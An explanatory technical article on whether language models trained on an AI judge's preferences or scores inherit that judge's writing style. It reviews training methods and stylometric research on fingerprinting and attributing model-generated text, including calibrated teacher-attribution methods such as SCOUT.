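# Testing whether a trained language model has taken on the writing style of its AI judge

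## How an AI judge's verdicts train another model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and many styles of writing. They then train it further to be an assistant that answers questions usefully, often with a second language model as the judge. The judge's verdict is either a preference between two answers or a score for one, and the training software adjusts the first model to make the kinds of answers the judge favours more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever selects the actions. The starting model is the policy as it was just before training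 on the verdicts.

A judge of this kind can also write, and its prose has habits. Whether a policy trained on its verdicts picks up those habits depends first on what passes from the judge to the policy, which differs a good deal between training methods.

### Learning from examples and from preferences

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer they consider good, and train the policy to make each token of that answer more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes this stage as imitation and includes style and format among the things it teaches. This is to be expected, since the procedure trains on every token in the same way, whether it conveys a fact or a stylistic habit.

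However, good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. Comparing two answers is easier. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, replied with only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, but opened with "As of my last update" and closed with advice to check a recent source. The second answer won. The record doesn't show whether it won for the name, the full sentence or the caution, and training the model to favor that answer makes all of these features more probable.

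The older way to use such comparisons is to train a reward model, a separate network that learns to score answers so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which would win. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the starting model.

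*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The method, DPO, trains on stored examples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the probabilities the starting model gave them. The update is larger when the policy still ranks the rejected answer higher. The policy generates no text during this training. Ideally the stored answers come from the starting model, but Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public collections of pairs, which contain a lot of text from other models.

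Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead uses text that the policy writes during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a mathematical model, introduced the method. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, 64 of them in that report, and a scorer gives each a number. GRPO then compares each score with the group's average. If the average is 0.7, training makes an answer that scored 0.9 more likely and an answer that scored 0.5 less likely. The original method also divides the difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores, but some later versions leave this out. If all the answers score the same, the group provides no training signal. In the basic form of the method, every token in an answer receives the same credit, so a cheerful opening line is reinforced as much as the correct result below it. *DeepSeekMath* used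 a trained reward model as the scorer, but the scorer is now often a language model acting as judge.

### Where AI feedback came from

At first, paid human annotators made the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced part of that work with a language model. They had an assistant write two answers to each of a large set of harmful prompts, then gave a language model a multiple-choice question asking which answer better fit a principle from a short written list, the "constitution". The model's choices supplied the training data on harmlessness, while human labels still supplied the data on helpfulness. The team trained a reward model on both and used it to train the assistant, a method they called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

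Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. But it had also been fine-tuned on answers that a model had revised to fit the constitution, so the AI labels alone may not explain the preference. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback beat those from a merely fine-tuned model in 71% of human raters' comparisons, and summaries from the policy trained on human feedback did so in 73%. When raters compared the two policies with each other, they split evenly.

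Their set-up also shows how little of the judge's output is used in training. The judge received instructions, a text and two candidate summaries, and the researchers read off the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. They did this with the candidates in both orders, because order alone can sway the choice, and averaged the results. In some runs the judge first wrote out its reasoning, but the researchers added that reasoning only to the judge's next prompt, so it never reached the policy. In a second design, the judge rated each of the policy's new answers from 1 to 10, with no reward model in between, and this worked as well as the first or better.

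AI feedback spread largely because it costs less than human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. In *Lecture 7* of a course on these training methods, Lambert gives later estimates that imply a far larger gap, with a human preference costing one to ten dollars or more and a model's costing under a cent. He describes AI feedback as having become the default after some early debate, but notes that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The practice is clearly widespread in published work, but Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that nobody outside those laboratories knows the balance of human and AI preferences behind the latest models.

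The lecture also offers a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, whereas a model's are consistent but biased. The different tastes of many annotators partly cancel out, but a single judge model that favours tidy headings would apply that preference a hundred thousand times. The lecture adds that specialised judge models exist but rarely appear in documented training recipes, because strong general models already judge well. The typical judge is therefore a model that also answers questions for the public, so anyone can collect samples of its prose.

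### One prompt in three roles

One model can help train another as an author, a labeller or a scorer. The question about South Africa's president can illustrate all three roles.

Suppose first that GPT-4 writes a reply containing "As of my last update," and the reply goes into a fine-tuning set. The policy receives the prompt and the complete reply, and is trained to reproduce each token of that phrase without any verdict being involved. This is common practice, and according to Lambert, model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in fine-tuning sets.

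Suppose a third model acts as the judge and prefers a reply from GPT-4 to one from Flan-T5-XXL. Under DPO, the policy receives both replies and a label marking the winner, but no text written by the judge. If the policy later hedges its answers by mentioning its last update, that phrase comes from GPT-4. A judge that never writes that way could still have picked the reply because it gave the correct name. Labelling can therefore change a policy's style substantially without making it more like the judge's.

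When the AI judge acts as a scorer, the policy writes several replies, say eight, and the judge gives each one a number. All the text in the training step comes from the policy. If two of the replies open with a caveat about dates and score above the rest, such openings will become more common. The scores can't reward such an opening if none of the eight replies has one, though small changes over many steps may lead the policy to start producing them.

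In *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored groups of eight answers by a small model of Alibaba's Qwen family during training, using a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria for one prompt. Judging for fifty training steps cost about twelve dollars. *Autorubric* also used a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, to grade fresh answers from before and after training and check whether the improvement depended on the first judge. The second judge's grades also pointed to an improvement, but the result was inconclusive. In *Rubricon* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both scored a Qwen model during training and graded the finished model, so any writing style this judge rates highly would raise both the training scores and the final grade. Style can affect the verdict even when the judge uses a rubric. One rubric in Lambert's slides, for a museum exhibition, requires exactly five artifacts, which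 anyone can count, but it also asks for engaging language, and the judge has to decide what engaging means.

A training pipeline can use the same model to write training answers at one stage and score the trained model's answers at another. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes such a case. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote answers for the fine-tuning set of the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think. In the DPO stage that followed, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. No judge compared them because the team assumed that the larger model's answer was better. The team then applied reinforcement learning with a method built on GRPO. Programs checked the answers in mathematics, code and instruction following, while Qwen3 32B gave answers in general chat, about a fifth of the prompts,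 a score between 0 and 1.

The DPO results show that text affects a model differently in a preference pair than in a fine-tuning set. When the team fine-tuned a development version of the policy on Qwen3 32B's answers alone, its average over a set of benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used the same kind of answers as the preferred half of DPO pairs, the average rose to 72.9. The policy learns mostly from the difference between the two answers in a pair. Habits that the large and small Qwen models share appear in both answers, so they should largely cancel out. This is an inference, because the team measured ability and not style.

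Olmo 3 also shows how another model's text can influence a policy that is never shown it. For some chat prompts, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, and the team had prepared part of this material by rewriting existing examples with GPT-4.1. On these prompts, a policy can score higher by writing answers closer to the reference.

An AI judge acts as labeller for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without long reasoning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the model's DPO data include 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, a little under half of the total. If each verdict is only a choice between two answers, the judge contributes at most 125,000 bits to those pairs, about sixteen kilobytes, or the size of a plain-text file of some 2,500 words. That is little compared with the millions of words in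 the answers, but a simple leaning, such as a steady preference for bulleted lists, takes very few bits to convey.

### Style as evidence of origin

A judge's style could reach the policy by two routes. The obvious one is the text route, which comes from the author role: the policy trains to reproduce text that the judge or a related model wrote, and inherits the style from it. The verdict route is less certain, because the policy receives only the judge's preferences or scores. The judge would have to favour answers that resemble its own writing, and the policy would have to be able to produce such answers, and neither is certain. People often admire prose quite unlike their own, and a model might likewise reward writing unlike its own.

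Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can help an outsider test whether a model has taken on its judge's style. The field developed around disputes over human authorship. Its most famous case concerns twelve of the *Federalist* papers, which either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison might have written. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace attributed them to Madison, largely on the rates of small words such as "upon", which Hamilton used often and Madison hardly ever. Such words are good evidence because they depend little on the topic and writers seldom pay attention to them.

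Lambert notes in passing that different language models show different patterns in the text they generate, and he gives this as a reason to collect preferences on answers from the same model family as the one being trained. The patterns of wording, format and content that distinguish one model's text from others' are its fingerprint. With enough samples from known models, a program can learn their fingerprints and identify the most likely source of a new text.

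Recognising who wrote a text is easier than recognising which judge trained the writer. Suppose someone found that Olmo 3 Think resembles Qwen3 32B. The resemblance might come from the scores Qwen3 32B gave in the last training stage, but it could equally come from the preferred answers it wrote for the stage before, or from the fine-tuning answers written by QwQ-32B, which has the same developer. Comparing the finished policy with the starting model would exclude any resemblance that was already there when the scoring began. Even then, any competent judge might have produced the same change toward Qwen's style, for instance if they all reward longer and more orderly answers. An imprint, in the strict sense, is a change that this judge caused and another would not have, so an investigator has to know what a different judge would have done to the same starting model.

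## What makes a model's writing recognisable

A policy can drift toward its judge's style only if the judge has one, meaning habits that stay much the same from topic to topic and differ from those of other models. To check this, researchers give several models the same prompts and train a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. They then test the classifier on answers kept out of its training. If it names the right model more often than chance would, the models' outputs differ, and whatever the classifier relies on is part of what makes their writing recognisable.

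### Accuracy as a definition

For two models that contribute equal numbers of answers, this definition has an exact meaning. Each model gives every possible answer some probability. The overlap between the models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It runs from 0, if they never write the same thing, to 1, if they give every answer the same probability. No classifier can have an expected accuracy above 1 − overlap/2. With complete overlap, the best possible result is 50%, the same as guessing. An accuracy of 99% means that the overlap is at most about 2%.

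Low accuracy doesn't rule out a fingerprint, though high accuracy can establish one. The models may write alike, but the classifier may also be too weak or have had too few examples.

Early work used methods from the study of human authors. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech, and fed the counts to a standard classifier built from many small decision trees. On one collection, with texts by people, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5, the classifier's average F1 was 0.94. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses a source's texts or attributes other texts to that source.) When the task was to tell machine text from human text, a change of subject reduced performance only a little, but performance fell on text from models absent from the training data.

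### Five chat models

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment that later work usually starts from. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat systems (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) to prompts from UltraChat, a large set of dialogues and instructions. They used 10,000 answers per system to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. The classifier was a language model adapted to turn the first 512 tokens of an answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a final layer that maps the embedding to one of the five systems. It identified the right system 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they trained it on two systems at a time, its lowest accuracy was 97.2%, for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

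Much of this accuracy doesn't depend on a powerful classifier. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 91.1% on the same task, and a simple statistical model using only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5%. Classification also doesn't require much text. Accuracy was around 50% with a single token of the answer and levelled off at about 256 tokens.

A classifier might still succeed by learning something incidental, such as how each model handles UltraChat's particular prompts. Sun and colleagues checked this with four smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B), for which accuracy on the ordinary test was 96.3%, against 25% by chance. They trained on answers to one set of prompts and tested on answers to another, using four sets in all. Accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%. The lowest figures all came from testing on LMSYS-Chat, a record of real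 users' conversations, but even a classifier trained on that set reached only 91.8% there. The set is evidently harder, and changing the prompts reduced accuracy only slightly.

Length and layout could also explain why a model's writing is recognisable. The team asked the same four models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and accuracy fell only to 93.0%. When they asked for plain text without bold type or lists, it fell to 91.4%.

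More recent models are no harder to tell apart under these conditions. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of classifier on text from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models. They asked for 90 to 220 words of continuous prose with no headings, lists or introductory remarks, and the classifier identified the right model 99.6% of the time. Models can also be told apart when they all do the same narrow task. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each play an analyst of political statements. A small trained classifier scored an F1 of 0.991 on statements absent from its training data, and 0.978 on another 24 new statements.

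### Where the signal lies

To find out what the classifier was using, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in several ways, each removing some kinds of information and keeping others. They trained a new classifier on each altered version, so the results show how much identifying information remains, not how accurate the original classifier would be on the altered text. They also included the base versions of the four open models, which have not been trained as assistants. Base models continue a given text, here a passage from the web, instead of answering questions.

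| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four open assistants (chance 25%) | Their base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
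| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar, sentence structure and the order of the argument, leaving only which words the model used and how often. For the chat models, that is enough to identify which one wrote a text with 88.9% accuracy. Some of the evidence is the frequency of common words, which also helped identify Madison as the author of disputed *Federalist* papers. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" noticeably less than the other four models did. GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". But the shuffled words also include the nouns and verbs that carry the subject matter, so this test doesn't separate how a model writes from what it writes about.

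Shuffling the letters destroys the words as well. All five models use letters in nearly the same proportions, and accuracy drops to 39.1%. Sun and colleagues describe this as approaching chance, though it is almost twice the chance level. Answer length, which shuffling doesn't change, may explain some of the accuracy above chance.

For the formatting test, the team replaced all the ordinary text with "xxx" and kept only the marks for bold, italics, headings, lists and code. A classifier given only these marks was still right 73.1% of the time. Claude, for example, wrote many answers with no bold type or headings, which the other models did less often. The same test does poorly on base models because they mostly write plain text. But formatting is hardly necessary for recognition, because removing both it and the punctuation lowered accuracy on the chat models by only two percentage points.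 Different features of the text carry much of the same information, so the accuracies in the table can't be added up or treated as shares of what makes a model recognisable.

The rewriting tests change the words but keep the message. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased every answer, accuracy was still 91.4%. After translation into Chinese, which removes practically every English word, it was 91.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice in revealing the source. That is a little too strong, because a paraphrase or translation also preserves the order of the points, the number of examples and roughly the length, none of which is quite meaning. The shuffled answers also show that word choice is nearly sufficient by itself. Summarising is a harsher test, since it removes most of the detail and organisation. Accuracy on the summaries was 58.1%, almost three times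 chance, which suggests that the models differ even in which main points they make.

Because the clues duplicate one another, removing them one at a time understates how much they matter together. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, removed several at once. They took one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, and collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts. A simple classifier using layout, grammar, vocabulary and embeddings identified the source model 81% of the time, against a chance level of 12.5%. Accuracy fell to 67% when they cut words from both ends of each answer, removed the formatting, punctuation and symbols, and put everything into lower case. It fell to 72% when they only paraphrased the full answer, and to 56% when they paraphrased it and then removed formatting, case, punctuation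 and symbols. At 56%, the classifier still did much better than chance but misidentified the source of nearly half the texts. With just 50 words of this heavily altered text, it was right 22% to 27% of the time, and did best with words from the end of the answer.

How recognisable a model's writing is also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which they had divided by type of task. It identified 95% of the answers that argued a case or gave advice, but only 36% of those that rewrote a given text and 39% of those that combined given sources. Reworking someone else's material leaves less room for the model's own habits. Dietrich's near-perfect scores for models in a fixed role need not contradict this, because those models still produced their own reasoning and wording, and the classifier had trained on examples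 of the same task.

### Families and their members

All these comparisons are between models from different developers. Models from the same developer usually share much of their training data and procedure, and they are harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), accuracy fell to 59.8%, where chance is 25%. When they compared two sizes at a time, accuracy was lowest for the 14- and 32-billion versions, at 63.1%, and was 85.5% for the 14- and 72-billion versions. Modarres and colleagues found accuracies between 61% and 72% for pairs of Llama models, where chance is 50%. Llama models from different generations were often easier to tell apart than models of different sizes.

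The result is different when the training differs. Sun's team could distinguish the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from its own base version with 96.8% accuracy. This is partly because the trained model writes answers while the base version continues text, but it also shows that training a model as an assistant, the stage that uses an AI judge's verdicts, gives it a recognisably new way of writing. McGovern's team had also found that text from chat models was easier to detect as machine-written than text from base models.

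A model's fingerprint would be of little use if it changed with the software's settings. For each token, the software can take the most probable option or draw one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely ones. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of four such methods had produced an answer by Llama 3.1 8B. When comparing two methods at a time, the classifiers were right 50.0% to 59.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When choosing among five temperatures, they were right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Settings therefore have a detectable effect on the text, but a far smaller one than a change of model.

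New versions are a bigger problem. Ko and colleagues trained their classifiers on one version from each of five model families, then tested them on three later versions from each. The accuracy of the method taken from Sun's team fell from 99.6% to 72.0%. It had fallen only to 95.0% when the subjects changed from news and reviews to patents and forum questions and the models received a new system prompt (their standing instructions). With both new versions and new subjects, accuracy was 65.3%, still more than three times chance.

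Part of the loss comes from the kind of classifier. A classifier trained only to separate five particular models may rely on quirks that disappear in the next release. Ko and colleagues instead adapted a language model to reproduce each family's text, then assigned each new text to the family whose adapted model gave its tokens the highest probabilities, with a limit on how much any one token could count. This method, called ATLAS, identified the correct family for 84.3% of texts by later versions, so a family's style persists from one release to the next, though it also changes.

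Without special training, the leading models can now often identify the developer of the model that wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. They gave other models one text at a time, with no list of candidates, and asked for the developer, family and exact version of the model that wrote it. For texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer at least about 98% of the time. For the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, Fable 5.2 named the exact version correctly only once, and the three detectors usually named an older model by the same developer.

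This is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears that a developer's models all write alike. Opus 5.5 identified the exact version for about half the texts by three models released before mid-2025, and for none by the 2026 models. However distinctive a model's prose is, a detector can hardly identify it if the model was scarcely known when the detector's training data were collected. The Qwen and Llama experiments are better evidence on this point because the classifier had examples from every candidate.

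Some methods identify a model version from its answers to prompts designed for that purpose. *LLMmap* (2025) sends a model eight such prompts and identifies which of 42 versions it is with over 95% accuracy, according to the survey of earlier work in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026). The survey calls this active fingerprinting; passive fingerprinting uses whatever text is available. Active methods can exploit behaviour that has little to do with prose style, so their success doesn't show that the versions write differently in ordinary use.

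In ordinary text, a fingerprint identifies a model's family more reliably than the individual model. This limits tests for a judge's influence. If a policy's answers look like Qwen's, the similarity is evidence of a link to Alibaba's models in general, not to the particular one that acted as judge.

### Separability and resemblance

A classifier's high accuracy shows that two models can be told apart, but not how different they are. Accuracy reaches its maximum once the models' answers no longer overlap, so it can't measure any further difference. For example, a classifier could perfectly separate Claude from a copy that ended every answer with the same odd phrase but otherwise wrote identically.

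Real models can be told apart for equally slight reasons. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three small models from scratch on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's initial parameters and the order in which it receives the data. A classifier identified the source of 46% of texts, where chance would be 33%. When they fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on the same instructions in three different orders, the figure was about 40%. These effects are small, and in longer runs the models became harder to tell apart as training went on. But they mean that two policies trained under the same judge could probably be told apart, and that being able to tell a policy from its starting model is not evidence that the policy has taken on the judge's style.

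Even closely related models can be very easy to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues compared three large models with smaller models distilled from them, that is, trained to imitate them. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time for the pair based on Mistral NeMo, but only 75% for the Llama pair and 78% for the Gemma pair. The Mistral result doesn't show that the smaller model writes less like the larger one than like an unrelated model, because the experiment didn't make that comparison.

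How similar two models' writing appears also depends on the measure. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, gathered about three million texts, nearly all from 12 models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the least similar pairs by overlap in wording, but they were close by embeddings. The study's classifier also made most of its mistakes between closely related models such as these two.

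A classifier trained on five models can also only label a text with one of those five names, even if a sixth model or a person wrote it. Sun's team used this by leaving a model out of training and recording which name the classifier gave its answers, but even the closest match among a few models may not be similar. Dietrich added a fifth label, "unknown", for texts by Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the classifier scored an F1 of 0.951 for that label on new statements. This only partly solves the problem, because examples from two models can't represent every other model.

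Removing the list doesn't solve the problem, because a detector can still name only developers it has learned about. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI or Anthropic for most texts, regardless of which model wrote them. The three better detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. The team examined the detectors' reasons to see whether such answers reflected a similarity in style or a default guess. For most of the open models' texts attributed to Claude, the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, so Claude was probably just a familiar default. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, they did cite such traits, including a dry wit that they cited far less often for earlier Kimi and GLM models.

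## Measuring how close one model's style is to another's

A classifier that recognises several models can also show which of them another model most resembles. Sun and colleagues took six models, their five chat models and Microsoft's Phi-4, and trained a classifier on five at a time, then used it to classify answers from the sixth. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT (here GPT-4o), and tended to assign Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT too. It assigned most of DeepSeek's answers (76.0%) and ChatGPT's answers (55.9%) to Phi-4.

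The classifier had to choose one of five names, so its choice of ChatGPT for Grok's text doesn't show that Grok learned from ChatGPT's answers. Someone who had to label Portuguese as French, Japanese or Korean would choose French nearly every time, because it is the nearest of the three. But Portuguese doesn't descend from French. The two languages are similar because they have a common ancestor, and two chat models might be similar because they trained on much the same text.

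The result for ChatGPT also shows that the classifier can't determine the direction of influence. Any influence probably ran from ChatGPT to Phi-4, because Phi-4 came out months after GPT-4o and its training data included a lot of text written by other models. ChatGPT may also simply write in a typical way, in which case models with quite different histories would all match it. A better measure would need to correct for candidates that are close to every model, allow the answer "none of these", and use a suitable definition of closeness.

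### Words, meanings and sentence patterns

The simplest definition of closeness is the share of words two texts have in common. ROUGE-1, a standard measure of this kind, runs from 0 to 1. Sun's team found an average of 0.66 for two answers by the same model to the same prompt, and 0.50 for answers by different models. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, so "large" counts as close to "big". On a rescaled version, the averages were 0.48 for the same model and 0.22 for different models.

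These measures reflect a text's subject as well as its author. Two good answers about photosynthesis will share many words whoever wrote them. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) showed how easily this misleads in *Who Taught You That?*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019 (the student), on texts by one of five larger models (the teacher), then tried to identify the teacher from the student's new texts. When Llama 3 8B was the teacher, the student's explanations for a set of science questions were slightly closer in word counts to those of the 70B Llama and Mixtral (0.56 each) than to its teacher's (0.54). BERTScore also ranked the larger Llama above the teacher. Overall, similarity scores identified teachers little better than guessing.

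This is compatible with the earlier finding that shuffled words are nearly enough to identify a chat model, because a trained classifier learns which words matter. It can give "certainly" a lot of weight and "chlorophyll" none, whereas a plain similarity score counts both.

Comparing meanings has the opposite weakness, because it largely ignores style and format. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, trained a Qwen model on a larger model's answers, which raised the average similarity in meaning between their answers from 0.788 to 0.862. Another language model saw an answer from each and had to pick the larger model's. Its advantage over guessing was 15.8 percentage points before the training and 8.1 points after it. Some of the differences that still identified the trained model were in style and format.

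A third approach replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, which removes most of the subject matter but keeps the sentence structure. Wadhwa's team trained a classifier on the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech. For students trained on commonsense questions, it identified the right teacher about two thirds of the time, compared with about half for a classifier using word sequences and 20% for guessing. Word sequences did slightly better on general instructions, perhaps because parts of speech don't capture vocabulary. For example, "delve" and "look" are both labeled as verbs.

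### Burrows's Delta

Stylometry had already found a way to make a similarity score give more weight to telling words. In 2002 John Burrows introduced a measure called Delta, which compares how often two texts use the most frequent words in a collection. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, give the formula. For each word, let p be its frequency in a text, μ its average frequency across the collection, and σ its standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency varies from text to text. The word's standardised frequency is

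z = (p − μ) / σ

and Delta is the average, over all the chosen words, of the absolute difference between the two texts' z values.

Suppose "the" makes up 6% of one text and 5% of another, and its standard deviation across the collection is one percentage point. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives a difference of 1. If "upon" makes up 0.3% of the first text and 0.1% of the second, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, it contributes a difference of 4, although the raw gap is only a fifth as large. "Upon" contributes more because most authors in the collection use it at much the same rate, so a gap of that size is unusual.

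Whether a difference counts as large therefore depends on a reference group. The average μ cancels out when Delta subtracts one z value from the other, so only the spread affects the result. The average matters in Cosine Delta, a later variant that treats two texts as more alike when both use a word more often than the collection's average, or both use it less often. According to Pronin and Kazartsev, no variant is best for every collection and task.

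To attribute a text, a researcher computes the text's distance from each candidate author's profile and picks the nearest, as *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) does for that novel. Used this way, Delta always yields a candidate, even if none of them wrote the text. *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same author?* (2024) tested Delta on a case with a known answer, since Robert Galbraith is J. K. Rowling's pen name. Some forms of Delta worked and others gave uncertain results. The most promising was an impostor method, which checks whether a candidate's writing is closer to the disputed text than the writing of unrelated authors is.

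### Calibrating against a pool of models

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a method called SCOUT. It is designed to identify which of several candidate models wrote the text that a student trained on, even if the student has since had other training. It needs only written answers from the student and the candidates to the same prompts, usually 200.

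SCOUT first labels the parts of speech, punctuation and formatting marks in the first 2,000 characters of each answer, then counts every sequence of three, four or five labels. For example, "Let me try" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. The ten patterns most characteristic of Qwen3 8B in the team's comparisons all come from variants of "let me", and the leading patterns of Llama 3.3 70B come from headings such as "## Step 2:". The counts therefore reflect layout and stock phrases as well as grammar.

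SCOUT then averages the counts over each candidate's answers to get that candidate's profile. Patterns that all the candidates use at similar rates can't help tell them apart. For each pattern, SCOUT therefore divides the standard deviation of the candidates' rates by their average, and drops the 15% of patterns with the lowest results.

The distance from a student S to a candidate A is

D(S, A) = average over prompts of [1 − cos(S's answer, A's profile)]

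The cosine, cos, compares the proportions of the remaining patterns. It is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the answer and the profile share no patterns, so a small D means similar writing.

Some candidates are close to everyone, however, and SCOUT corrects for this by measuring how far the other candidates are from A. Call the average of their distances m(A) and the standard deviation σ(A). The calibrated score is

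Z(S, A) = [D(S, A) − m(A)] / σ(A)

Subtracting m(A) is called centring, and dividing by σ(A) is called scaling. A negative score means the student is closer to A than the other candidates usually are, and the lowest score marks the best match.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a student's distance is 0.30 to model A and 0.35 to model B. On raw distance, A is the match. But suppose the other models in the pool are on average 0.28 from A and 0.45 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. The scores are then

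Z(S, A) = (0.30 − 0.28) / 0.05 = +0.4

Z(S, B) = (0.35 − 0.45) / 0.05 = −2.0

The student is slightly further from A than other models typically are, but much closer to B than they are. The calibrated match is therefore B, even though the student is nearer to A. If ChatGPT writes in a typical way, it has the same advantage as A, and centring would remove it.

One candidate always has the lowest score, even when none of them was the teacher. SCOUT therefore names no teacher if the gap between the lowest score and the next lowest is below a threshold. In the example, the gap between A and B is 2.4. If a third model scored −1.9, the gap would be only 0.1, and it would be sensible to conclude that the evidence doesn't favour any candidate. The team set the threshold using other students whose teachers they knew.

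### How well SCOUT finds a teacher

The main test used two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model, and twelve descendants that various groups made by training those two further. After the distillation, ten of the twelve were trained only with rewards or self-play, and the other two were trained on more text from R1. Jang's team gave SCOUT ten candidates, including R1. SCOUT traced all twelve descendants to R1 on each of four sets of prompts, two of mathematics and two of general conversation. It also matched the two original models, from before the distillation, to candidates other than R1.

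Calibration was needed to trace most of the descendants on conversation prompts. Raw distance, D, was enough to trace all twelve on both sets of mathematics prompts, but only two on one conversation set and one on the other. The twelve are not independent successes because they come from two parents with the same teacher. The result also depended on the filter. On one of the conversation sets, SCOUT traced all twelve descendants when it dropped 10% or 15% of the patterns, but only one when it dropped none or 25%. The team describes 10% to 15% as a stable region, but that range is narrow and the same setting might not work for other models.

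A second experiment tested abstention. The team trained small models on about a thousand answers each from GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3 8B, and kept the students that improved, 19 for mathematics and 19 for conversation. The pool contained the three teachers and one unrelated candidate, Gemma 3 27B. A detection counted only if SCOUT picked the correct teacher on two prompt sets, each time by a gap significantly above the threshold. SCOUT detected the teacher of 18 mathematics students and 15 conversation students. When the team removed the true teacher from the pool, SCOUT accepted none of the remaining candidates.

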